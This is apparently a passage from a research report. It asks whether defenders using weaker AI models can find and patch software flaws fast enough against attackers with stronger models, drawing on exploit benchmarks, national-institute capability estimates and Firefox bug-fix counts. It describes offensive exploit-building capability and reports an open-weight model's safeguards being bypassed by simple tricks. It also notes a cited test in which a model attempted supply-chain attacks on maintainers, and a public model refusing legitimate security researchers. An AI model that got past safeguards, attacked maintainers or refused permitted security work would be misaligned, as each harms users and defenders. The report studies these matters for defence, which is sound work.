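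The system used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and was tested on 101 known flaws in C, C++ and Java programs. In 41 runs, the attacking agent got past a patch that had already stopped the original exploit. It found 68 such bypasses in total, though some may be variations on one another. Its success rate did not clearly fall as the patches improved. It was 41% in the first round, 37% in the second and about half in the last two, which only 15 and eight runs reached, respectively.

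To test the final patches, the researchers wrote 324 exploits that neither agent had seen and that the maintainers' official fixes block. Patches written in a single pass blocked an average of 78.1% of the exploits for each flaw, and patches from the full method blocked 84.7%. Attacking the patch accounted for about 3.8 points of this gain. Having the first proof accounted for about 2.7 points, which is small enough to be due to chance. The full method cost $2.09 per flaw, compared with $0.45 for a single pass.

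The official fixes were also incomplete for 40 of the 101 flaws, where the researchers found at least one exploit that still worked. In 2016, for example, the developers of plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives, added a check that files stay inside the chosen folder. The check compared only the beginning of the folder's name, so it also accepted a neighbouring folder whose longer name began the same way. The developers corrected it in 2025. On exploits that the official fixes had missed, P2Patch raised the average share blocked from 42.1% to 62.5%. An AI that attacks its own repair can therefore sometimes do better than the program's maintainers.

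This helps a defender with the weaker AI only up to a point, because a weaker model's rehearsal can't expose a bypass that only a stronger attacker would find. Iranmanesh and colleagues used the same model for attack and repair in every run, and results varied with the model. GLM 5.2 found bypasses in 47% of runs and ended with 92.1% of the hidden exploits blocked. GPT-5.6-luna found bypasses in 31% of runs and ended with 59.4% blocked, mainly because it left a third of the flaws without an acceptable patch.

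### What a newer model adds

*Certifying Ghosts* argues that defence keeps up with attack because both draw on the same ability. Testing this requires a weaker and a stronger model in the same harness, since the harness alone can change scores substantially. In Shen and colleagues' test, Opus 4.8 scored nine points lower in OpenHands than in Claude Code. Each pair below shares a harness and a developer. The basic test is the ordinary patch score in BountyBench and the exploit or crash test in the last three studies.

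| Test | Weaker and stronger model | Attack | Repair, basic test | Repair, stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BountyBench* | o4-mini, o3 | 32.5% → 47.5% | 90% → 90% | not measured |
| Heldt and colleagues | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.5 | 77.0% → 96.2% | 83.7% → 85.2% | not measured |
| Shen and colleagues | GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol | not measured | 96.2% → 98.1% | 42.3% → 58.2% |
| Shen and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.8 | not measured | 85.9% → 93.0% | 38.0% → 47.9% |
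| Shen and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.5 Flash | not measured | 57.7% → 77.9% | 31.5% → 44.1% |
| Le and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.0, Opus 4.7 | not measured | 77.7% → 90.2% | 43.8% → 60.7% |

Only two pairs of models were tested on both attack and repair. In each, the stronger model scored 15 to 19 points higher at attack and barely higher at repair, which counts against the argument in *Certifying Ghosts* (2026). But the basic repair scores in these two pairs were already between 84% and 90%, and the basic test can miss large improvements at that level. In the GPT-5 row, the stronger model gained two points on the basic test and 16 on the stricter one. GPT-5.5 may likewise write better patches than GPT-5.3-Codex in ways the 209-flaw test could not detect.

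On the stricter tests, repair improved by 10 to 17 points, roughly as much as attack did in the first two rows. Attack still seems to be ahead. OpenAI reports that its agents completed 33.3% of smart-contract exploits with GPT-5 and 71.0% with GPT-5.3-Codex, just over six months later. Repair under strict checks rose by only 16 points between GPT-5 and the later GPT-5.6 Sol, although on different software. None of these studies measured attack and strictly checked repair on the same flaws with several generations of one model, which would be needed to settle the question.

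The effect of a lag in repair alone is easier to estimate. A defender who used GPT-5.3-Codex instead of GPT-5.5 would repair three fewer of the 209 disclosed flaws. On Shen and colleagues' stricter test, a defender who used GPT-5 instead of GPT-5.6 Sol would correctly repair about 90 of the 213 flaws instead of 124, or 27% fewer. Another 115 or so GPT-5 patches would stop the original crash but still be wrong, so the defender would probably believe those flaws were fixed.

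## Weaker and stronger models compared on the same code

All those repairs began with a known flaw. A defender with a weaker model also has to find flaws, and a dispute over whether weaker models can do this began within two days of Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

### Two old flaws and eight cheap models

Anthropic illustrated Mythos Preview's abilities with a few flaws that had survived for decades in well-known software. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort extracted the functions containing two of these flaws and showed the code to eight small or cheap models. Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. He argues that the system around a model matters more than the model.

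The first flaw was a 17-year-old buffer overflow in the file-sharing code of the operating system FreeBSD. It is like the one in the password checker, except that the overlong data comes from the network. All eight models detected it, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

The second flaw, in OpenBSD's networking code, was 27 years old and much subtler. The code never checks one lower limit, so very large numbers can wrap around and pass two comparisons that should never both be true. The program then uses a null pointer. Only GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, worked out the whole chain, and Kimi K2 worked out part of it.

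A reader soon reported that one of the models still called the FreeBSD function vulnerable after the repair. Fort then ran six models on both the original and the repaired code, three times per version.

| Model | Saw the FreeBSD flaw | Recognised the repaired code as safe | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | whole chain |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | called the code safe |
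| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | missed |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | missed |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | part of the chain |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | last step only |

Twelve of the 18 runs on the repaired function produced false alarms. In most of these, the model assumed that the length of the incoming data could be negative, which its data type rules out. Three models gave the same verdict on the flawed and repaired versions every time, so their verdict on the flawed version is weak evidence that they understood the code, although they did describe the overflow correctly.

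Model size and price predicted the results poorly. Fort also tested more than 25 models on a short Java program that looks vulnerable but isn't. The small GPT-OSS-20b got it right, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.5 got it wrong.

### The same flaws without hints

Fort's models received one function that somebody had already chosen, and the OpenBSD prompt told them to consider numbers wrapping around. Fort concedes that the results are an upper bound on how well these models would do when starting from a whole program.

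*Needles and haystacks* (2026), by Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, removed the hints. It gave five models the same two flaws and ran each model eight times per flaw. Three were leading closed models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two were from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. When the models had to search the whole file, only three of the 80 runs named the right function as their main finding, and none explained the flaw fully.

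The models did much better when given only the function. The three leading models recognised the FreeBSD overflow in all 24 runs. On the OpenBSD function, Opus 4.6 found all three parts of the flaw in one run and two parts in the other seven, while Gemini missed the flaw every time. Semgrep's summary that no model found either flaw without "extremely revealing hints" is therefore too strong for the FreeBSD flaw.

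Eight runs are also too few to show that a model can't find a flaw. A model that finds a flaw in 30% of its runs has about a 1 in 17 chance of missing it in all eight. Neither Fort nor Semgrep ran Mythos Preview under the same conditions, so we don't know how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from Anthropic's harness. In Semgrep's test, narrowing the search from a file to a function mattered more than switching from Qwen to Opus, which gives Fort's argument some support.

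### Searching everything with a cheap model

In *System Over Model*, Fort answers the objection with a simple scanner that gives every file in a program to a cheap model, rather than choosing where to look. The model first writes a short briefing on the file, including where outside data enters it. It then uses the briefing to look for flaws. Finally, it reviews each suspected flaw several times, and can search the rest of the code for evidence.

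Six models found the FreeBSD flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the file that contained it, and did not report it in 17 of 18 runs on the repaired version. GPT-OSS-20b had earlier flagged the repaired function as vulnerable in all three runs, but this time it did not flag it in any of three. The score counts only false reports of that one flaw, so a model could score well while reporting many false flaws elsewhere in the file.

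Fort then scanned the FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, with GPT-5.4-nano. Hundreds of suspected flaws remained after the model reviewed its own findings. Fort used coding assistants to examine the 30 to 40 that the scanner ranked highest, and several were real. One was a memory error about 26 years old, whose severity FreeBSD's security team was still assessing. All the scans and tests together cost less than $100.

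A cheap model can therefore find real, unreported flaws in heavily examined code. But the scanner reliably found only a handful of the 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE found with its full system, and Fort expects this approach to miss many of the more complex ones. He also doesn't report rediscovering the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw. The weaker models seem to miss mainly flaws that require several steps of reasoning, rather than flaws in obscure places.

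clearbluejar, in *System Over Model, Tested*, repeated the experiment on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models small enough for a single consumer graphics card. (The author teaches a course on such methods.) Both models missed the known flaw at first. When clearbluejar ran the failing step again, Gemma 4 31B found the flaw in 17 of 17 attempts, and GPT-OSS-20b kept it in 11 of 14. The first misses were bad luck rather than a limit of the models, and a defender who scans only once would not have known.

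The false reports were harder to eliminate. Gemma's scan marked 30 findings as valid. clearbluejar checked all of them against the code and found one real defect, which was not the flaw in question. Having the same model also check whether an attacker could reach each suspected flaw cut the 30 to five. The post describes the five as reachable but harmless, which suggests that this check also removed the real defect.

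AISLE now says that defenders don't need powerful, expensive models to find security flaws. It also reports more than 200 published vulnerabilities that it found with widely available models or ones derived from open-source models. That is a strong record for a complete system with experts behind it, but we can't tell from it what the same system would find with a stronger model.

### Why false alarms cost the defender more

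An attacker can stop at the first real flaw, but a defender has to go through the whole list. Suppose a scan produces 300 reports in random order, ten of them real. On average, the attacker has to check about 27 reports to find one real flaw, while the defender has to check about 274 to find all ten.

Checking a report also takes more effort and carries more risk for the defender. An attacker can try every report on a private copy of the program and loses only computing time when one fails. The defender needs someone who knows the code to read each report, and a mistaken repair can break working software. Maintainers who receive mostly false reports may stop reading them and miss the real ones.

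Flaws are also rare compared with the amount of code, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false reports. If 35 of FreeBSD's 35,000 kernel files contained a serious flaw, a model that wrongly flagged 1% of the others would produce 350 false reports. At the two-thirds rate in Fort's test of the repaired function, it would produce more than 23,000.

The defender can filter the reports more strictly, but every filter discards some real flaws. GPT-OSS-20b dropped the FreeBSD flaw in three of 14 repeated reviews. Losing a fifth of the real flaws hardly matters to an attacker, but a defender who discards those flaws leaves them in the code. Requiring a working proof of vulnerability is a better filter, but a defender with a weaker model can use it only for flaws that the model can trigger.

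### The stages of exploit building

The models may differ more in building exploits than in finding flaws. Semgrep, in *Mythos*, judged that the model's biggest advance was in building exploits. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, measured that ability in stages, using 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the programs in web pages.

The AI received a description of each flaw and the patch for it, so it didn't have to find the flaws itself. It had 300 turns, each with a round of thinking and one action. Automatic checks recorded how far it got. For example, to earn credit for reading memory, an exploit had to return a random number that the checker had just placed there, so the AI could not earn credit just by claiming success.

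The table shows the number of flaws on which each model reached each stage in at least one of three attempts. V8's sandbox is an area of memory meant to contain the damage from such flaws.

| Model | Reached the flawed code | Triggered the flaw | Gained some control inside the sandbox | Got beyond the sandbox | Ran code of its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
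| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.7 widens at each stage. It triggered about one and a half times as many flaws and gained control inside the sandbox on about three times as many. It got beyond the sandbox on 21 flaws, while Opus 4.7 did so on none. The weaker models mostly didn't run out of turns, so more turns alone might not have helped them. GPT-5.5 did use one flaw to run its own code when it worked in Codex, its developer's harness.

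This pattern is good for defenders, who mainly need the second stage. GPT-5.5 could prove 27 flaws real, almost three-quarters as many as Mythos Preview, though it could exploit hardly any of them. Anthropic found a similar pattern with a set of Firefox flaws that Opus 4.6 had discovered. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview, starting from the same flaws, succeeded 181 times. Mozilla had already repaired all of these flaws before Mythos Preview was tested on them. A weaker model had helped remove flaws that a much stronger one could have used, which is the most encouraging result here for a defender with the weaker model. The comparison doesn't show how many flaws Opus 4.6 missed.

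A defender who can't build exploits has a harder time telling which flaws are urgent. Mozilla avoids this problem by treating certain memory errors as exploitable without checking, but that requires enough people to fix them all.

Exploit building soon became more common. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a perfect score on the public version of ExploitBench. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 39.0% on a version rebuilt from the previous three months' flaws. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, or the model may have learned from published exploits for the older ones.

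Astra also did better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at finding new flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the two models on the same challenges.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the difficulty labels are rough. But a defender with Sol would have solved fewer than half as many hard challenges as an attacker with Astra.

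### The experiment nobody has published

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have had a weaker model search and patch a program and a stronger one then attack the result. The contests and patching exchanges covered earlier mostly used one model on both sides. The comparisons in this section instead give the weaker and stronger models the same task.

Separate scores can't replace that experiment. A weaker defender removes mostly the easy flaws, so the stronger model's success rate on a mix of easy and hard flaws is a poor guide to how well it would do on those that remain.

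### The lag in months

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate of the time lag between open-weight models and stronger ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a small program. It also used a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

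The last row below is a later estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI. It comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses a different set of tests.

| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from January to September 2025 | AISI, internal tests | leading models | 6 to 10 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
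| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | almost 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI, combined index | leading models | 6 to 7 |

AISI concluded that the lag had narrowed to between four and seven months, but warned that the closed models used for comparison came before the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Later in July, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a newer open-weight model, Kimi K3, and the results justified that warning (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading models. On ExploitBench, it did not exploit any of the 41 flaws to run its own code, while the leading models did so with 20 on average.

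Epoch AI's October figure is at the upper end of AISI's range. The tests differ, so this doesn't prove that the lag has grown again, but there is no sign that it kept shrinking.

These figures describe an attacker or defender who has only open-weight models. A defender who can pay for the best public model is closer to the frontier. But open-weight models are cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, a defender can make almost 45 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help with flaws that are hard, but not impossible, for the open model to find.

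### From months to task length

The same lag matters more when progress is faster. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measured progress by the length of the tasks models complete. For each task, AISI timed or estimated how long a human expert would need. It then calculated the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

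In February 2026 AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If the doubling time is T, a lag of L months corresponds to a ratio of

2^(L/T)

With a doubling time T of 4.7 months, a lag of four months gives a ratio of 1.8 and a lag of seven months gives 2.8, so the leading model can complete tasks about two to three times as long as the open-weight model can with the same reliability. Leaving out any single model moved AISI's estimate of the doubling time to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a separate estimate of 5.7 months by Lyptus Research. Across all these estimates, the ratio is between about 1.6 and 3.3.

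If task length fairly measured how hard flaws are to find, this ratio could be converted into a number of flaws by assuming, as in the search models, that they are spread evenly across doublings of difficulty. A ratio of 1.8 to 2.8 covers about 0.9 to 1.5 doublings, so a program with ten flaws per doubling would have some 9 to 15 that the leading model finds reliably and the weaker one doesn't. The weaker model could still find some of them by trying repeatedly.

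AISI's tasks involve attacking small, self-contained systems, so the ratio doesn't measure how well models repair code or search millions of lines of it for a flaw that may not exist. AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, so the results understate what newer models can do. Even with this limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in every attempt, so the tests were too easy to show how far ahead it was.

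A model that is only somewhat behind on average can still be unable to do a particular task that matters. Kimi K3, for example, scored zero on the last stage of ExploitBench. AISI's hardest simulated network has stronger security than the earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke into it on every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

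### Head starts for chosen defenders

Anthropic gave its Project Glasswing partners early access to Mythos Preview and up to $100 million in usage credits, and promised $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. OpenAI also has a programme for defenders, called Daybreak. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.5 Cyber model to security professionals at first.

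On 29 September, 25 weeks after the Glasswing announcement, Fasano and colleagues wrote that comparable models "have now arrived", referring to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that can also build complete exploits on its own. In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the date fits Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag. The Glasswing partners therefore had roughly half a year's lead, but only over attackers who depend on open-weight models.

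A half-year lead is about what the models of withholding suggest defenders need in favourable cases, but it helps only those who have access, and only with code they can repair. A small project outside the programme benefits when a partner fixes a library it uses, but flaws in the project's own code remain unfixed. Private software that no partner can read does not benefit.

Safeguards on public models can also block some defenders. OpenAI makes Astra refuse more kinds of security requests from accounts it considers higher risk. Finding a flaw looks much the same whether the aim is to fix it or exploit it, so if OpenAI misjudges a legitimate researcher, that researcher loses help that an attacker can still get from an open-weight model.

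When an equal open-weight model appears, the excluded defenders and the attackers get it on the same day. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the AI company Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. But attackers can also use the new model to study the partners' published fixes, as Lee (2026) did with GLM-5.3 and Firefox in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*. Attackers may also adapt sooner than defenders. A critic quoted by The Next Web said that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot.

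## What repeated AI searches of deployed software have found

Nobody has published an experiment in which a weaker model repairs a program and a stronger one then attacks it, but something similar happened with Firefox in 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 searched the browser's code early in the year, and Mozilla fixed the flaws it found. The much stronger Claude Mythos Preview searched the code within weeks, and a model from OpenAI had also searched it by November. If a later search finds a flaw in code that existed during the earlier searches, each of those searches either missed the flaw or didn't cover that code.

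### Three searches of Firefox

Firefox was a hard target because security researchers had studied it for decades and fuzzers ran on it continuously, as Anthropic's red team noted in a statement quoted in Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Opus 4.6 still found its first flaw within 20 minutes, according to SC Media's *Mozilla fixes 22 Firefox vulnerabilities discovered by Anthropic’s Claude AI*. The flaw was in the JavaScript engine, which runs the programs in web pages. After human researchers had checked it, Mozilla invited Anthropic to send further findings in bulk. Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in total, 14 of which were high-severity. Mozilla uses that rating for flaws that an attacker can trigger through a user's ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page.

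Mozilla then ran Mythos Preview itself, and Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 of the flaws the model found. Among them, Mozilla describes a 15-year-old mistake in the code for captions on web forms and a 20-year-old one in the code for XSLT, a language for transforming documents.

In early November OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised in security work. InternetUA's *Компанія OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports that the model had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that Mozilla itself assigned the severity rating and had begun to ship fixes.

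| Model | Who ran the search | Flaws reported | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 22 | 14 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Mozilla | 271 | 180 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | OpenAI | 81 | 81 |

The last column gives the fairer comparison because OpenAI's figure covers only high-severity flaws. Each number in it is roughly the minimum number of flaws that the earlier searches left in the code. Firefox 150 came out only eight weeks after Firefox 148, which fixed the flaws Opus 4.6 had found, so most of the 180 flaws were probably in the code when Opus 4.6 searched it. An attacker who had Mythos Preview in March could have found them while Mozilla was still working with the weaker model.

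### How much of the jump was due to the model

Mythos Preview found twelve times as many flaws as Opus 4.6. Mozilla credits the increase equally to better models and better ways of using them. After receiving Anthropic's reports, Mozilla's engineers built their own harness on top of their fuzzing system. They first tried it on a small scale with Opus 4.6, watching the runs in a terminal and asking only for sandbox escapes. Later they ran it across many virtual machines, which also increased the computing power used.

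The figure of 22 also excludes the vulnerabilities Mozilla found itself before Mythos Preview arrived. Attack & Defense's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026), from Mozilla's security team, mentions dozens of additional vulnerabilities. According to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026), Mozilla fixed an average of 21.5 security bugs a month in 2025 and 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026. If AI searches account for the whole rise, they found roughly 90 flaws in those two months.

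In April, Mozilla fixed about 308 flaws that Mythos Preview had found, 271 of them in Firefox 150 and about 37 in other releases. By these figures, the increase was three- or fourfold rather than twelvefold.

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April. Outsiders had reported 41 of them, models other than Mythos Preview had found about 37 in the same harness, and fuzzing and other methods had found about 37 more. Mythos Preview may not yet have searched the relevant code when some of these bugs were found, so it didn't necessarily miss them all. But weaker models were still useful to Mozilla even when it had a much stronger one.

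Nearly all the reports from the harness seem to describe real bugs. Mozilla's Brian Grinstead said in Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* that the harness had produced fewer than 15 false alarms in total. He attributed this to having a clear test of success. Such a test is easiest to define for memory errors, so the counts are weaker evidence about other kinds of flaw.

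### The 167 fixes in Firefox 159

Mozilla released Firefox 159 on 27 October with fixes for 167 vulnerabilities. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) lists 108 as high severity, 52 as moderate and seven as low. Most were memory errors, according to OpenNET's *Релиз Firefox 159* (2026).

TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) attributes only dozens of the 167 security flaws fixed in Firefox 159 to OpenAI's tools, although its headline credits them with all 167. Even if the release had fixed all 81 flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found, the other 86 would have come from other searches. Fixes for the flaws OpenAI found were probably spread over several releases, since Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 154* (2026) had already credited an OpenAI researcher with high-severity flaws in August.

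The 167 looks more unusual than it is because Mozilla changed how it counts vulnerabilities. Publicly known vulnerabilities receive identifiers called CVE numbers, and Mozilla often used to assign a single number to a group of memory flaws that its own staff had found. Firefox 150 had three such groups, containing 154, 55 and 107 bugs. One entry for Firefox 152, listed in secualive.jp's *CVE 2026 12326*, covers 50 bugs. According to Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026), every bug now gets its own entry.

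The number of entries therefore rises suddenly in the autumn. *Firefox получил огромный пакет безопасности* (Antipov, 2026) reported almost 30 high-severity vulnerabilities in a mid-September update, compared with 108 in Firefox 159 six weeks later. The new rule may account for much of that difference.

If we count individual bugs instead, the weekly number of fixes had fallen slightly since the spring. Mozilla fixed about 99 security bugs a week in April. By October it was releasing a new version every two weeks rather than every four, so the 167 fixes in Firefox 159 come to about 84 a week. That is about 15% below the April rate, though one release may not be typical. High-severity flaws made up a similar share each time, at 64% of Opus 4.6's finds, 66% of Mythos Preview's finds in Firefox 150, and 65% of the fixes in Firefox 159.

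Release counts also depend on when Mozilla fixed the flaws, which can be long after someone found them. Mozilla's bug tracker numbers reports in order of arrival. Eleven of the 50 bugs listed for Firefox 152 in June have lower numbers than a bug Mozilla had already fixed by early May, so they were reported in the spring or earlier. Two of the first 20 flaws listed for Firefox 158 in October had been reported before mid-June.

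### Old flaws or new code

Some of the later finds could be in code that did not exist in April. Thunderbird, Mozilla's email program, allows a rough check because it shares much of its code with Firefox. Mozilla maintains a current version and an older one, based on code from about July, that gets fixes but few new features. According to Security NEXT's *「Thunderbird」に深刻な脆弱性* (2026), Mozilla fixed 115 flaws in the current version on 24 November and 91 in the older one.

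If the 91 are among the 115, about four-fifths of the flaws were in code at least four months old. The share is higher for high-severity flaws, at 55 of 62. Both shares may be underestimates, because maintainers do not always copy minor fixes to an older version. New code therefore accounts for only a small part of the flaws searchers were still finding in November.

### What a count says about the flaws that remain

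A search that finds many flaws may have found nearly all of them or only a small part. If it finds c flaws, and these are a share q of those present, the number remaining is

c × (1 − q) / q

GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious flaws in the browser. If the search found 90% of the serious flaws, 9 remain. If it found half, 81 remain, and if it found 10%, 729 remain. The count alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the browser has few serious flaws left or hundreds.

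Successive counts could give an estimate of q if the searches were equally thorough. Each search would then find the same share of the remaining vulnerabilities, so the counts would fall steadily. But the number of high-severity vulnerabilities found rose from 14 to 180, then fell to 81. The fall is weak evidence that fewer vulnerabilities remain, because the last two searches used different models and methods, and Mozilla kept searching and fixing vulnerabilities between them.

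A better method is to have two systems search the same version independently and compare their lists. Suppose one finds 100 flaws and the other finds 80, 40 of which are also on the first list. The second system found 40% of the flaws on the first list. If it also found 40% of all the flaws, there are 200 in total, 60 of which neither system has found. This estimate is usually too low, because both systems tend to find the easy flaws, and it doesn't cover flaws that neither can reach.

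### Whether different AI systems find the same flaws

Searches of Firefox can't provide these two lists, because Mozilla fixes flaws between searches. Once Mozilla had fixed a flaw that Mythos Preview found in April, OpenAI's model could not find it in the current version.

GPT-6 Cyber's search provides the closest thing to a measurement of overlap. InternetUA reports that, besides the 81 new flaws, the model helped show that 30 known bugs were more serious than people had thought. Those 30 are 27% of the 111 findings. The real overlap is probably larger, because this figure leaves out known bugs that were already rated correctly and everything Mozilla had fixed earlier.

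The credits for Firefox 158 suggest that Mozilla and OpenAI concentrated on different parts of the browser. Of the first 20 flaws on Mozilla's list, all of high severity, Mozilla found nine, OpenAI six and other people five. Five of OpenAI's six were in the JavaScript engine or its WebAssembly component, which runs compiled programs in web pages. None of Mozilla's nine were there, and most were in networking, graphics and storage. The sample is small, but the two OpenAI finds near the top of the Firefox 154 list were also in the JavaScript engine or WebAssembly.

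Mozilla wrote in May that its scans concentrated on particular files and functions, chosen with help from people and automatic signals. Mythos Preview may therefore have been able to find many of GPT-6 Cyber's 81 flaws if Mozilla had directed it to the right files. The 81 flaws do show that one careful search leaves serious flaws even in an obvious place to look. The JavaScript engine was an obvious place because Opus 4.6 had found its first flaw there eight months earlier.

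Searches of other software suggest that how much searchers' findings overlap depends on how hard the flaws are to find, as the two-searcher model predicts. Fort's cheap models mostly found the same FreeBSD overflow, but his scanner reliably found only a few of the flaws that AISLE's full system had found in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic.

### Known flaws that looked harmless

The 30 re-rated Firefox bugs suggest a risk that the search models leave out. A weaker defender can find a flaw, misjudge it as harmless and put off the repair, while a stronger attacker who finds the same flaw may see how to exploit it.

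OpenAI's models tried to turn flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, into exploits that give an ordinary user control of the machine. According to InternetUA, GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 flaws and built working exploits for 948 of them. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol built working exploits for 166 with the same research setup.

A maintainer who fixed only the flaws that Sol could exploit would have left at least 782 that the newer model could exploit. OpenAI sent the kernel's developers 304 critical findings with suggested fixes. A model that reproduces a flaw has not necessarily discovered it, so these figures are better evidence about exploit building than about how many flaws earlier searches missed.

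Mozilla reduces this risk by treating certain memory errors as exploitable and by fixing many moderate and low-severity bugs as an extra precaution.

### Mozilla's claim that defenders can win

When Firefox 150 came out, Bobby Holley, Mozilla's chief technology officer for Firefox, wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively" (TechRepublic, *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, 2026). This claim depends on Mozilla's view that the number of flaws is finite.

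According to SC Media's *Firefox report offers early insight into Claude Mythos AI model*, the Firefox team said an elite human researcher could have found any of the flaws it had seen. The team also did not expect future models to reveal kinds of flaw that people can't understand.

Six months of further searching don't yet show defenders winning, though they can't refute a claim that defenders have a chance to win. If Mozilla had been close to finding every flaw in April, the number of fixes should have dropped sharply by the autumn, but in late October it was still close to its April rate. Mozilla acknowledged in May that it had not found all of the browser's hidden bugs. The emergency updates fixed far fewer flaws. Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 159.0.1* (2026) lists one high-severity flaw and *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 160.0.1* (2026) lists two, all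 found by Mozilla's own staff. Because these updates come between the regular ones, they are weak evidence about the total.

The remark about elite humans has held up better. The autumn lists consist of familiar mistakes, such as wrong boundary checks, integer overflows and uses of memory the program has already released. People outside Mozilla and OpenAI still found flaws that both companies had missed or not yet reported, although some of these people may have used AI.

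The remark is less reassuring than it sounds, because it is easier to see how an expert could have found a flaw after somebody has explained it. Experts had 20 years to find the one in XSLT. Noelle Murata of the security company Xcape told SC Media that the real danger had always been the sheer number of expert-level bugs, which stay hidden because there are too few experts to look for them.

The Firefox team could judge only the flaws that Mythos Preview had found, so its remark may not apply to flaws that model could not find. If the remark did apply to every flaw, the remaining flaws would be hard but not impossible for the weaker AI to find, and a defender could make up for the weaker model with extra effort. Epoch AI's discovery of an unpublished Firefox flaw with a weaker model is consistent with this.

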